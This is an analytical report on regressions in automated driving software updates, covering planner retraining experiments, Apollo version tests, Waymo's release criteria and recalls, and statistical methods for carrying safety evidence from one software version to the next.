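On average, training PlanTF on one group of scenarios flipped the outcome in more than a quarter of the scenarios from other groups. The pass rate for those scenarios fell by at most six percentage points, because many flips from pass to fail were offset by flips from fail to pass. Some flips were due to chance, since two runs of the same training with different random seeds disagreed on 4 to 13 of the 56 scenarios.

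Diffusion Planner initially passed 48 scenarios, and training on one group of logs caused most of its regressions. With one training method, the planner that trained on this group last failed 28 scenarios it had previously passed and passed two it had previously failed. When the same group came earlier, training on the next group reversed most of the damage, but in a real fleet the damaged version might already have been released. Mixing in stored examples from earlier groups prevented the collapse, except when the harmful group came first and no examples had been stored yet.

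Whether an update looked like an improvement also depended on the test. One quick test compares a planner's intended path with the recorded driver's path, without letting the planner drive. Six of the 12 PlanTF updates did better than the original on this test, but all 12 scored lower than the original when they drove in simulation. A company that used the quick test to approve releases would have approved six worse planners, though some were only slightly worse.

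These results are better evidence of how updates fail than of how often commercial updates do. Training on one group at a time is a harsh method. Training on all the groups together recovered much of the loss, though the planners still did not beat the originals. The planners also received the positions of other road users directly instead of having to detect them. The small number of scenarios in the initial tests does not explain the result, however. When the team retested eight of the updated planners on 630 scenarios, all scored below the versions they had replaced.

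### Successive versions of Apollo

Baidu's Apollo is an open-source automated driving system, so researchers can download and test several versions. *On-Demand Scenario Generation for Testing Automated Driving Systems* (2025) scored three versions on 600 simulated scenarios each, using a scale on which 100 is the safest.

| Scenario type | Apollo 7.0 | Apollo 8.0 | Apollo 9.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car ahead brakes suddenly | 80.9 | 89.1 | 87.8 |
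| Car cuts in on a highway | 65.9 | 91.3 | 90.4 |
| Car cuts in, another at the left rear | 97.7 | 98.7 | 98.6 |
| Crossing car takes priority | 83.8 | 85.6 | 86.7 |
| Left turn without signals | 68.8 | 76.7 | 85.2 |
| Right turn without signals | 50.3 | 61.8 | 61.7 |
| Average | 74.6 | 83.9 | 85.1 |

Version 8.0 improved on every type after its developers fixed 52 planning faults and eight control faults. Version 9.0 raised the average again but scored lower on four of the six types. Those drops are at most 1.4 points and could be noise, and for that version the developers had mostly reorganized the code without changing how the car drives.

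*LawBreaker* (2022) found a clearer regression from Apollo 5.0 to 6.0. An automated search varied traffic and weather to make each version break Chinese traffic laws. Version 5.0 broke 12 of the 22 provisions tested, and version 6.0 broke the same 12 and two more. The search also found 77 crash scenarios for version 5.0 and 96 for version 6.0, a gap that two equally safe versions would produce by chance about one time in six. The study attributed the regression to a new deep-learning model in the decision software, which drove more aggressively than the hand-written rules it replaced.

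Neither study can provide a count of negative flips, because the researchers appear to have searched for new scenarios for each version instead of replaying a fixed set. Similar comparisons are hard to find for Autoware, another open driving system, or openpilot, an open driver-assistance system.

Bug histories are available for Apollo, Autoware and openpilot, but they mostly describe where faults were, not which update introduced them. According to *A Survey on Automated Driving System Testing* (2022), Garcia and colleagues classified 499 bugs in Apollo and Autoware by cause, symptom and component. Tang and colleagues found 235 bugs in openpilot, 31 percent of them involving the interface with particular car models and 26 percent involving planning or control.

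Researchers have struggled to turn these histories into tests for regressions. *Towards Automated Driving Violation Cause Analysis in Scenario-Based Testing* (2024) started from 9,711 merged code changes but ended up with so few reproducible safety bugs that the researchers inserted faults by hand. *Scenario-Based Test Reduction and Prioritization for Multi-Module Autonomous Driving Systems* (2022) also used artificial faults, because most of Apollo's real changes touched several modules at once. The researchers could not alter Apollo's neural networks, which Baidu supplies as finished files, so their benchmark leaves out retrained networks, a likely source of negative flips.

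Rerunning every test after every update takes a long time, even for simple systems. Bombarda, Carminati and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Analysis of CPSs Over-the-air Updates*, simulated five updates to cruise control and lane keeping on seven car models. All 224 tests had passed before the updates, and one full run took 59 hours. The team, which included General Motors engineers, first reran the tests that had passed most narrowly. If a car must stay 20 meters behind the next one, for example, a test in which it came within 21 meters would be rerun before one in which it stayed 40 meters back. On average, choosing tests this way saved 3.3 hours but missed about one in five of the tests that the update had broken. The method works best for small changes, since a large one can break tests that used to pass easily.

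### What Waymo discloses about its release checks

Waymo wrote in Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* (2025) that no automated driving company had previously described its safety process in such detail. It applies the same analysis to safety-relevant updates, new areas and new vehicles. Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues (2025), in *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk*, list the twelve criteria. Four of them are especially relevant to regressions:

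- Waymo predicts the release's collision rate from real and simulated events, and compares it with human drivers and with earlier releases.
- The release has to avoid collisions about as well as a model of an attentive human driver when other road users cause the danger.
- It has to reach minimum scores on groups of traffic-law scenarios, and Waymo compares its failures per mile or per encounter with targets for selected rules.
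- It has to meet targets for improper stops, slow driving and delays to other vehicles.

Specialists report on each criterion to a committee of senior staff, which makes a recommendation to Waymo's Safety Board. The board can also cap the fleet's mileage, divide it between cities and set the stages of the rollout. No criterion automatically overrules the others, though single events have blocked releases. The paper contains no targets and no results for any release, so outsiders cannot tell how large a drop Waymo would accept.

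*Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) describes the collision-avoidance tests Waymo ran before starting driverless service in San Francisco and central Phoenix, which covered over 13,000 scenarios in 35 groups. The new release met the acceptance criteria but did worse than its predecessor in one group, in which a pedestrian crosses in front of the car. It braked earlier and harder, while the old release had braked lightly and passed close by. Waymo considered the new behavior more cautious and made no change, even though it led to more simulated collisions.

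That decision may have been sensible, but it shows that a release can do worse than its predecessor and still pass, because the standard for passing is the model human driver. Very small regressions would also be hard to detect. When Waymo ran the same software about ten times, the collision score for a group of scenarios typically varied by up to 1.5 percent of the scenarios in the group, or five or six scenarios in a group of average size.

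Waymo also checked its scenario library for gaps. It reviewed 419 simulated collisions that followed takeovers by test drivers, and 106 of them matched no scenario in the library. Almost half of those 106 involved vehicles leaving driveways or parking spots in unexpected ways. A Zoox robotaxi hit a car at a driveway in 2025, so other developers may have had a similar gap.

### Which recalled faults tests could have caught

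Waymo's collision-avoidance tests cover dangers that other road users create, so they miss most of its recalled faults. Its traffic-law tests had a better chance of catching the school bus fault. The old release waited properly, so replaying recorded encounters with stopped school buses on the August release would have revealed negative flips, cases that the old release handled correctly and the new one did not. The replay would have had to run until the stopped car set off again, and to include the whole driving software, because the fault arose between two parts that each worked on their own. It would also have needed hundreds of buses, because 50 replays would probably miss a fault that affects one bus in 100. The faulty cars set off to avoid blocking others, so the release may even have improved Waymo's results for delays and improper stops.

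To catch the fault behind Cruise's collision with an articulated bus, engineers needed a test in which such a bus slowed down while its rear half hid its front half. That test is easy to write once somebody has thought of it, and Cruise may have had recordings of similar situations from San Francisco. Tesla's October 2021 fault arose between two of the car's chips, so catching it required a test on the car's own computer instead of a simulator that runs only the driving software.

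Comparing two releases cannot reveal a latent fault, because both releases fail. To find one, engineers need a test scenario with a fixed pass mark, and for several recalls nobody seems to have written one. Waymo's pole crash, for example, happened only because four conditions occurred at once, and the towed pickup case involved a vehicle that pointed one way and moved another.

Bombarda and colleagues' simulator stops at the first collision and records a failure. This saves time when the collision itself is the fault, but in Cruise's pedestrian crash it would have left out everything the car did after the impact.

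After a crash, engineers can add the recorded case to their tests, but writing variations with the same cause is difficult. In *Bug2Scenario*, Cao, Mao and colleagues (2026) used a language model to vary the traffic, route and weather in simulated failures of Autoware, and reviewers judged whether each new failure had the same cause. In one case, the car had originally collided with another road user in its path, but when the model was given only the type of failure, it produced a scenario in which the car ran a red light. Giving the model an analysis of the cause raised the share of variations that strictly kept the cause by 6.7 percentage points, which could be chance. When borderline cases were included, the gain was 10.6 points and statistically significant.

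Tests that reproduce the cause of a failure are useful for checking a specific repair, but they can miss the same dangerous behavior when it has another cause. Tests built around Waymo's yielding fault, for example, would not have included a remote assistant's wrong answer. Waymo also needed tests that fail whenever the car passes a school bus with its stop arm extended, whatever the reason.

### From simulation to commercial fleets

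The Apollo experiments gave the software correct information about surrounding objects, so they could not reveal failures to detect construction signs or a person lying beside the car. Results also differ between simulators. *Digital Twins Are Not Monozygotic* (2020) tested a driver-assistance system in two industry simulators. Of 229 unsafe scenarios generated in the first, only 78 were still unsafe in the second. Of 236 generated in the second, 212 were still unsafe in the first.

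Waymo checks its simulator by repeating about 70 scenarios on a test track with soft mannequins, and expects at least as many collisions in simulation as on the track. This is a good safeguard against a simulator that underestimates collisions with pedestrians and cyclists. It is weaker evidence of the simulator's accuracy for crashes that cannot be staged safely with mannequins, such as a truck merging into the car at freeway speed.

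Replaying recorded drives can also create false regressions. *Autonomy 2.0* (2021) gives the example of a new version that drives more slowly than the recorded car. The vehicle behind follows its recorded path and runs into it, though a real driver would probably have braked.

Commercial companies have far more data than the researchers, can mix old and new examples in training, and can reject a bad candidate before it reaches the road. Their updates therefore probably break a much smaller share of solved cases than the PlanTF updates did. But retraining itself causes negative flips, so any company that retrains a network should expect some. Waymo gives its reviewers a report comparing performance measures across releases, and Tesla's internal documents use "regressions" as a measure. Neither company has published how many solved scenarios a typical release breaks.

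## Arguments over how much safety evidence carries to a new version

Retraining a network usually breaks some cases that the old one handled, so a company can't assume that its safety record fully applies to the next release. One view is that every past mile counts, whichever release was in use. Another is that each release starts with no evidence. A third is that past evidence counts only to the extent that there is reason to believe the new version is no worse. A group of reliability researchers, most of them at City, University of London, has worked out the mathematics of this third view.

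### Counting every mile

Waymo's public record comes closest to the first view because it pools every driverless mile. But Waymo uses a safety case, a documented argument that the system is safe enough, to decide whether new software is ready.

The best argument for pooling miles from different software versions is that most of the system stays the same between releases and that releases improve on average. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* describes an expectation that the machine-learning core of an automated car improves with testing. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2021) add in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation* that if a company can show convincingly that its changes do not reduce safety, any error from counting old miles as if the latest version had driven them will make the safety estimate too pessimistic.

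If a new version is certain to be better than the old one, the old version's reliability is a conservative estimate for it on release day, but this can stop being true once the new version has miles of its own. In *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020) found that an assessor who starts from the old software's reliability and then adds the new version's test results can be too optimistic, even when the new software is certain to be better.

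An invented example shows why. Suppose the old software is equally likely to have no dangerous fault or a fault that causes one crash per million miles, and the new version halves the crash rate of any such fault. If the new version then drives three million miles without a crash, an assessor who used the old crash rate would put the chance of a fault at about 5 percent. The correct figure is about 18 percent, because a milder fault is more likely to cause no crash over that distance. The expected crash rate is therefore nearly twice what the assessor believes, even though the update was an improvement.

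Releases may not improve on average. Bishop and colleagues warn that repairs to machine-learning systems could make the failure rate go up and down without a clear decline. The planner experiments are consistent with this, since no update measurably helped.

### Starting again at zero

IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems, has the strictest rule. It allows past use as evidence only for an identical system under identical conditions, according to *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety* (Salako, Strigini and Zhao, 2021). *Certified Control*, the 2021 paper on safety checks, applies a similar rule to any change in an automated car's code.

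The main argument for this rule is that safety depends on how the parts work together. *Who Improves the Robot?* (2026), a paper on robots that learn, points out that a new component can invalidate assumptions built into unchanged components, so a release needs evidence about all the components together. Waymo's school bus fault fits this description, because a new prediction method made an existing yielding feature send cars past buses that were loading.

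Developers' confidence in their work is also a poor substitute for evidence. Bishop and colleagues recall that early Space Shuttle software had a 1 in 67 chance per flight of failing to start, and that the first version of Ariane 5's control system was certain to destroy the rocket.

Salako and colleagues consider it reasonable to call the IEC rule "too Draconian". Small changes can ruin reliability but rarely do, so the old record remains relevant, though somewhat less so.

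### Carrying over what the change allows

Salako and colleagues instead ask how confident an assessor can be that the new version is no worse than the old one, and they count the old version's record only to that extent. They also require the assessor to justify each assumption and then compute the most pessimistic result those assumptions allow.

Waymo's approval process follows a similar idea but doesn't use the formula. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) calls readiness "not a one-time event" because the software, vehicles and operating domain keep changing. Favarò and colleagues wrote that Waymo's reviewers combine tests of the candidate release with data from earlier approved versions that "remain behaviorally relevant and in scope". How much they rely on each source can depend on the scope of the change.

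Philip Koopman's position is also closest to this view. Koopman (2023), in *Written Testimony of Dr. Philip Koopman*, told Congress that he is the primary author of UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous vehicles that encourages companies to use operating experience as evidence. He thought Waymo trusted its quick fixes before it understood the failures, and his criticism implies that a hurried change deserves little confidence.

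*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) takes the strict view that any change may invalidate fixed evidence. It recommends comparing each version with the one before, which leads to much the same practice.

### A minimum for confidence in the new version

The simplest form of the third view needs two numbers. Let A be the confidence that the old version met a safety target, such as a maximum rate of serious crashes. Let B be the confidence that the new version is no worse than the old one.

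If both statements are true, the new version meets the target. The chance that the first is false is 1 − A, and the chance that the second is false is 1 − B. The chance that at least one is false is at most the sum of the two, so confidence that the new version meets the target is at least 1 − (1 − A) − (1 − B) = A + B − 1. Salako and colleagues use the same expression in another notation.

If confidence that the old version is safe is 0.95, and confidence that the update did not make it less safe is 0.90, then confidence that the new version is safe is at least 0.85. Even if more driving on the old version raised the first figure to 1, that minimum would rise only to 0.90, because another 100 million miles on the old version would not remove the doubt about what the engineers changed.

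If the two doubts were independent, an assessor could multiply A by B and get 0.855, which is close to the guarantee. The gap is wider when confidence is low. If A and B are both 0.70, the guarantee is 0.40 and the product is 0.49.

The true confidence may be higher than the minimum, because a new version can be worse than the old one and still meet the target. This is the strongest argument for pooling. A release could triple Waymo's injury crash rate and still do better than human drivers. If engineers are 99 percent sure that the old release had less than a third of the human rate, and 99 percent sure that the new one at most triples the old rate, they can be at least 98 percent sure that the new one beats human drivers. But this argument supports only the comparison with human drivers. It does not show whether the new release passes more school buses than the last one.

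Strigini (2025) recommended a similar fallback in workshop slides. A developer should support the main claim, such as an accident probability below one in 10 million, and also a weaker one, such as below one in 10,000, on separate grounds. The weaker claim limits the early risk if the main one turns out to be wrong.

Each further release adds uncertainty. The figures in the table start from 95 percent confidence in the first version and don't count anything learned from the miles driven since.

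| Confidence that each release is no worse than the last | Minimum after 1 release | After 6 | After 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 94% | 89% | 83% |
| 98% | 93% | 83% | 71% |
| 90% | 85% | 35% | None |

If developers release monthly and have 90 percent confidence that each release is no worse than its predecessor, more than one release a year could still be worse. After ten such releases, the original version's safety record no longer guarantees anything about the current version's safety.

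### What new miles add

Miles on the new version can raise confidence above B, and a strong record for the old version reduces how many of those miles the fleet needs. *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation* (Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini, 2022) works out the most pessimistic case for an old version with an unlimited failure-free record.

Suppose the target is at most one serious crash per 10 million miles, and the old version is certainly ten times safer than that. Engineers are 90 percent confident that the new version is no worse than the old one. In the most pessimistic case, the remaining 10 percent is a version that only just misses the target, because crashes would soon expose a much worse one. The odds that the new version meets the target therefore start at nine to one and improve with each crash-free mile. They reach 19 to one, or 95 percent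 confidence, after about eight million crash-free miles. Without any prior evidence, reaching that confidence would take about 30 million. A fleet that drives three million miles a week would cover the shorter distance in about three weeks and the longer one in ten.

Staged rollouts rely on similar reasoning. Bishop and colleagues calculated that if engineers are 90 percent confident that a system has no fault that could cause a mishap, a period without a mishap supports about 94 percent confidence that the next period, with five times as much driving, will also be free of them. The calculation assumes that the later driving resembles the earlier driving, which it would not if the first stage took place during the school holidays.

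### When a better old record lowers the guarantee

The A + B − 1 formula treats B as fixed as the old version accumulates miles, but B may fall. In one example that Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues discuss, the guaranteed confidence in the new system peaked after about 500 million failure-free uses of the old one and then declined.

The longer an old version runs without failing, the harder it is for a new version to be "no worse". Suppose an assessor knows only that software built with a newer method beats software built with an older method nine times out of ten. If one product built with the older method then runs for years without failing, it is probably unusually good, and a typical new product may not match it.

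The decline disappears if the assessor has reason to believe that the new version is at least as safe as the old one, however safe the old one was. Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues call this "unconditional improvement". A narrow repair to a known fault can come close to it if engineers can show that nothing else changed. A retrained network is more like a new product from the same factory, because training can change its outputs in cases nobody meant to affect.

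Their standard example is an added safety monitor that can only make a system act more safely. This works well for a nuclear reactor that can shut down, but a moving car has no action that is always safe, as the recalls over Pony.ai's shutdown and Zoox's needless braking showed. A monitor that brakes the car therefore needs its own evidence that it does not make the car less safe.

### Where confidence in a change could come from

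Most companies probably do not express B as a number. *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), an interview study at several companies, found that companies base release decisions on a mix of measurements, requirements and engineering judgment, without a universal threshold. An assessor can still ask what would justify a high or low value of B.

Most changes do little harm, so a small one deserves some extra confidence. But the label "small" is a weak guide to risk, since Waymo's school bus fault came from a change to a different function, prediction. Listing every part that uses the changed part's output and testing those parts together is more useful. Restrictions on where a car may drive deserve more confidence than most software changes. When Cruise switched off unprotected left turns, its cars could no longer fail at them, and they already had a record on the other maneuvers.

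Passing a set of tests raises B more when the tests catch more regressions. Suppose B is 0.90 before testing and a sound release always passes. If the tests catch 80 percent of bad releases, passing them raises B to about 0.98. If they catch 20 percent, B rises only to about 0.92. A company can estimate the catch rate by running its tests on old releases with known regressions, including the August 2025 release that drove past stopped school buses.

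The failures also have to be recorded in enough detail. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) describes an invented log of 50,000 decisions by a safety monitor, with two false alarms and two missed dangers. If the log recorded only "four failures", a new release that missed four dangers and gave no false alarms would look as good as the old one. Salako and Muhammad found that even a cautious analysis of such coarse data can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions.

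If Waymo had updated its driverless software monthly since March 2022, it would have made about 56 releases by November 2026. One of its recalls clearly involved a regression, and four others might have, which would put B between about 91 and 98 percent. These figures are probably too high, because they leave out regressions that Waymo caught late but did not recall, and those that nobody has noticed. They also average minor edits together with major rewrites.

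Outsiders have even weaker evidence. Dominik Roth acknowledges on his blog that new users or small samples can look like a regression in volunteers' logs. A company could do better by recording, before each release, how confident it is that the new version is no worse than the last, and later checking how often it was right. If one release in five turned out worse when the company had claimed 95 percent confidence, regulators would know how far to trust its next estimate.

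### New roads weaken both numbers

The method also applies when unchanged software moves to a new operating domain. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) examined this for automated cars. Salako and colleagues report that a record from one environment can greatly reduce the driving needed in another.

*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) gives the example of a car that drives in the same city in winter and then in summer. Difficult situations make up 14 percent of its winter driving and 9 percent of its summer driving, so the assessor is 90 percent confident that summer is no worse. The target is at most one failure per 1,000 driving situations. After 200 failure-free summer situations, the guaranteed confidence that the car meets this target is 84 percent without the winter record and 90 percent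 with 1,000 failure-free winter situations. The winter record adds about as much confidence as 120 more failure-free summer situations would, and a longer winter record would add little more.

That is an exchange rate of about eight to one for a move to easier conditions. Waymo's move from city streets to freeways was to harder ones. Its street record supported a high A for street driving but a much lower A for closed freeway lanes, and the unfamiliar hazards of freeway driving also lowered B.

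Suppose a company is 95 percent confident in its street driving but only 70 percent confident, based on tests, that its software handles freeway closures. It then changes the software for freeway use and is 80 percent confident that the change does no harm. The company is guaranteed only 50 percent confidence that the new version handles freeway closures, even though its overall record looks excellent.

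An assessor can therefore judge parts of the driving task separately. When California's DMV banned Waymo from freeways, it accepted the company's street record but in effect required almost entirely new evidence on closures.

### The cost of holding back an update

Requiring a fresh safety record for each new version would also delay repairs. If Waymo had needed one before fixing how its cars handled towed vehicles and gates, or Tesla before fixing false braking, the cars would have kept those faults in the meantime.

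The school bus fault gives a rough idea of the harm from delaying a fix to collect more miles. Waymo linked the fault to 13 illegal passes over about seven and a half weeks. If the company had needed 30 million clean miles before installing the hotfix, the old software would have stayed on the road for about ten more weeks at the fleet's pace, with perhaps 17 more passes. In practice the delay would have been far longer, because the fleet can't collect miles on software it isn't allowed to use. The company could have avoided these passes by suspending service near school buses, as Austin's school district demanded, but that would also have a downside if human drivers replaced the robotaxis.

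This argument supports releasing repairs quickly, but not assuming they work. Waymo's November hotfix was almost certainly worth installing because the old software had a known fault, but its cars continued to pass stopped school buses afterwards.

Starting from zero would also discard unfavorable evidence. In its post on the towed-truck recall, Waymo described it as a recall of "our previous software". If only the current version's miles counted, a company could clear a poor record by releasing an update. Salako and colleagues note that assessing a repaired system from scratch can be too optimistic if the assessor ignores what the fault revealed about the original assumptions. After the school bus recall, for example, Waymo had reason to doubt the tests the August release had passed, and those doubts should lower B for every later release that relies on the same tests.
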